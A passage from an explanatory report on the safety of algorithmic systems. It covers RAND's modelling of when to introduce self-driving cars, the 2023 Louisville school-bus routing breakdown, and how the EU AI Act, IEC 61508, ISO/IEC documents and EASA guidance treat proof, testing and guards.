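where M is the number of miles driven, a is the share driven by automated cars, and h and v are the deaths per mile with human and automated driving. The user chooses how these change over time, and the model adds up the years. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios for the United States:

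| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| About 90% better by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles automated by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Introducing self-driving cars early saves lives mainly because the cars improve with experience and buyers get used to them, so much safer cars become widely used sooner. The first cars prevent few deaths themselves. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that are 10 per cent safer and drive 5 per cent of the miles would prevent about 185 deaths a year. Cars that are 90 per cent safer and drive 80 per cent of the miles would prevent about 26,600.

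So the argument depends on whether the cars become safer because they are sold early. The model cannot settle this. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that it calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions and does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. If small test fleets could make the cars nearly perfect by 2035, waiting would cause far fewer additional deaths than the table shows.

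None of the model's listed inputs represents a fault that appears in every car at once. If the cars had reached the later stage and a bad software update made them 100 times as dangerous for one day, about 800 more people would die than on a normal day. The cars otherwise save about 73 lives a day, so on the model's terms they would make up for those deaths in 11 days. The public might not accept that reasoning. Kalra warns that a backlash against a crash by even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thinks the right time to introduce the cars is somewhere between the two policies.

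The total number of deaths also doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose that, of every 100 people who would have died with human drivers, automated cars save 30, mostly drunk drivers and their passengers, but kill 20 people who would have lived, mostly pedestrians whom the sensors miss. Deaths fall by 10 per cent, which satisfies the permissive policy, but pedestrians are worse off and never agreed to the exchange. Careful drivers may also be worse off, since someone with half the average risk who switches to a car 10 per cent safer than average raises that risk by 80 per cent.

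Defenders of early introduction can answer that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and that the people who die during a delay did not consent to the delay. This is a good answer if the new cars lower the risk for everyone. Regulators could ask for evidence of that by requiring

new risk for group k ≤ old risk for group k, for every group k of road users.

Such a rule would delay some cars that pass on average, but it would stop manufacturers from paying for one group's safety with another's.

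It is hard to show that a driverless car meets either standard. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that no accepted method existed for showing that such a car is safer than a human driver. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three it takes roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that a driverless car is no worse. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded a robotics company and had worked on Google's driverless car, and says that this did not influence the peer-reviewed report.

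### Louisville's buses

On 9 August 2023 the schools of Jefferson County, Kentucky, which includes Louisville, opened with new bus routes, start times and a new school choice system. GPS data in Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned, suggest that 68 per cent of recorded bus arrivals that morning came after the bell. Some children did not get home until nearly 10 p.m., WDRB reported. The district then cancelled two days of classes, according to PBS NewsHour's *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change* (2023).

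Louisville's bus routes came from AlphaRoute, a Boston company whose software Education Week (2023) described as artificial intelligence. As far as the public record shows, the software used conventional optimisation, not a learned policy. AlphaRoute grew out of work on Boston's school buses, and in JuliaHub's *AlphaRoute* its chief executive calls that work the backbone of much of what the company does. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, by Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, describes the Boston method. It generates several sets of routes for each school, then uses integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, to choose a combination that lets schools share buses. The company says many of its products also use machine learning, but there seems to be no public evidence that a trained model chose Louisville's routes.

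The district was short of drivers. It asked for greater efficiency, with less crowded buses, shorter rides and later starts for teenagers. AlphaRoute's notes translated this into reducing the number of buses, along with some rules about start times. They also changed several of the district's figures:

| | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
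| Time for each pupil to board | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The district wrote the question marks itself, and the auditors took them as a sign that its representative did not know the true values. For a run with 12 stops and 50 pupils, the district's figures give about 20 minutes for stopping and boarding, and AlphaRoute's give about 10. If the district was right, a bus with three such runs would be half an hour behind by the end of the third. Buses were in fact late more often as the morning went on, for 45 per cent of arrivals at schools that opened at 7:40, 74 per cent at 8:40 and 82 per cent at 9:40.

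The plan also lacked data on how many children rode the buses. AlphaRoute requested ridership figures only after the start times were fixed, and the district seems to have sent a list of all eligible children instead. Reserving seats for children who never ride uses up buses that could have shortened other routes.

AlphaRoute delivered its final routes on about 17 July, months later than the district had first expected. They largely omitted two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 pupils who were entitled to stay at their old schools. AlphaRoute blamed the delays on roughly 5,000 stops that the district added afterwards without updating travel times, and the superintendent acknowledged that the district had not allowed for the extra time. But Prismatic Services' estimates of the added stops needed to correct faults in the original plan total 5,018, almost the entire increase. Both explanations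 can be true, because the plan could have needed the stops even though the timetable had no room for them.

Several days before the start of term, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but they had no fallback plan. The new plan needed 567 buses, and staff had expected about 550 drivers. The district could not simply bring back the old system, because that had used 770 routes two years earlier. It had also dropped a proposal to change a small number of schools first, in August 2022, which would have tested the boarding times on a few buses while the rest ran as before.

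Responsibility remained in dispute. Spectrum News 13 (2023) reported that the district had paid AlphaRoute $265,000 and that the superintendent took the blame for how the district carried out the plan. The audit faulted both the district and AlphaRoute, which challenged the audit in a 16-page reply (Louisville Public Media, *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, 2024). Both also questioned the independence of the auditor, Prismatic Services, because it advised a Maryland district on routing. Prismatic answered that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software (Louisville Public Media, *JCPS, AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor*, 2024).

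The pupils bore most of the loss. District staff estimated that they had lost at least 18 million minutes of teaching by May 2024, or almost five hours for every pupil entitled to a bus, according to Louisville Public Media's *Jefferson County Board of Education overhauls school start times again* (2024). In April the school board voted 4–3 to end transport to all but four of its magnet schools, which offer specialised programmes to pupils from across the district.

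After the vote, 982 pupils were expected to leave their magnet schools. Louisville Public Media found in the district's own survey that Black pupils made up 37 per cent of magnet enrolment but 44 per cent of those leaving, and that pupils learning English made up 6 per cent of enrolment but 16 per cent of those leaving (*Black, Latino, low-income and immigrant students most likely to leave magnets*, 2024). The district replied that the cuts were the most equitable response to the driver shortage and that most Black pupils were staying. The board restored some of the buses in January 2025 (Louisville Public Media, 2025).

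The driver shortage came before the software, so the routing plan did not cause all of this. Still, the case shows that conventional mathematics gives little protection when its inputs are wrong. Even a proof that no plan could use fewer buses would have relied on the wrong assumption that buses spend 30 seconds at a stop.

### Legal and technical requirements

High-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act of 2024 include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals give fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre as an example. A learned scheduler that only packs jobs onto machines would probably not count, even if its failure slowed thousands of websites.

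The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, keep logs, and design them so that a person can intervene or stop them. The systems must also be robust, which providers can achieve through means such as backup and fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require a mathematical proof.

These duties were due to apply to safety components in infrastructure from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own approval rules.

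IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Testing can rarely show that software meets this requirement, so the standard grades development methods by level. The 2010 edition highly recommends formal proof at the highest level and advises against using AI to correct faults at every level except the lowest. Designers can keep a learned controller outside the safety function and have a separate, conventional mechanism enforce the limits, as in the Simplex design.

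Two documents from ISO and IEC deal with AI directly. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI by how far existing safety methods can cover it and how much it affects safety. It describes supervision by conventional components as one way to reduce risk, but as a report it imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to prove that a neural network's output stays stable over a stated range of inputs.

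The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist or work alongside people, and includes only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data. They must also bound how much worse the model may do on new inputs, which is the kind of statistical guarantee that data-driven algorithm design provides. If this evidence is insufficient, EASA expects another layer of protection, such as a monitor that can hand over to a traditional backup.

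| | Proof | Test evidence | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | Required | Human oversight required; a technical backup is optional |
| IEC 61508 | Highly recommended at the top level | Required | A common way to keep complex software outside the safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirement | No requirement | Described as an option |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Method for a stated range of inputs | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
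| EASA concept paper | Statistical bounds; formal methods can help | Expected | Expected where other evidence falls short |

A routing plan like Louisville's would probably fall outside all of these, even in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation from the definition of AI, and a school-bus timetable is not a safety component in managing road traffic. Passengers would then depend on the contract between the operator and its supplier. Prismatic Services found that Louisville's contract set no deadline for AlphaRoute to deliver the final routes, and the families who relied on those routes were not parties to the contract.
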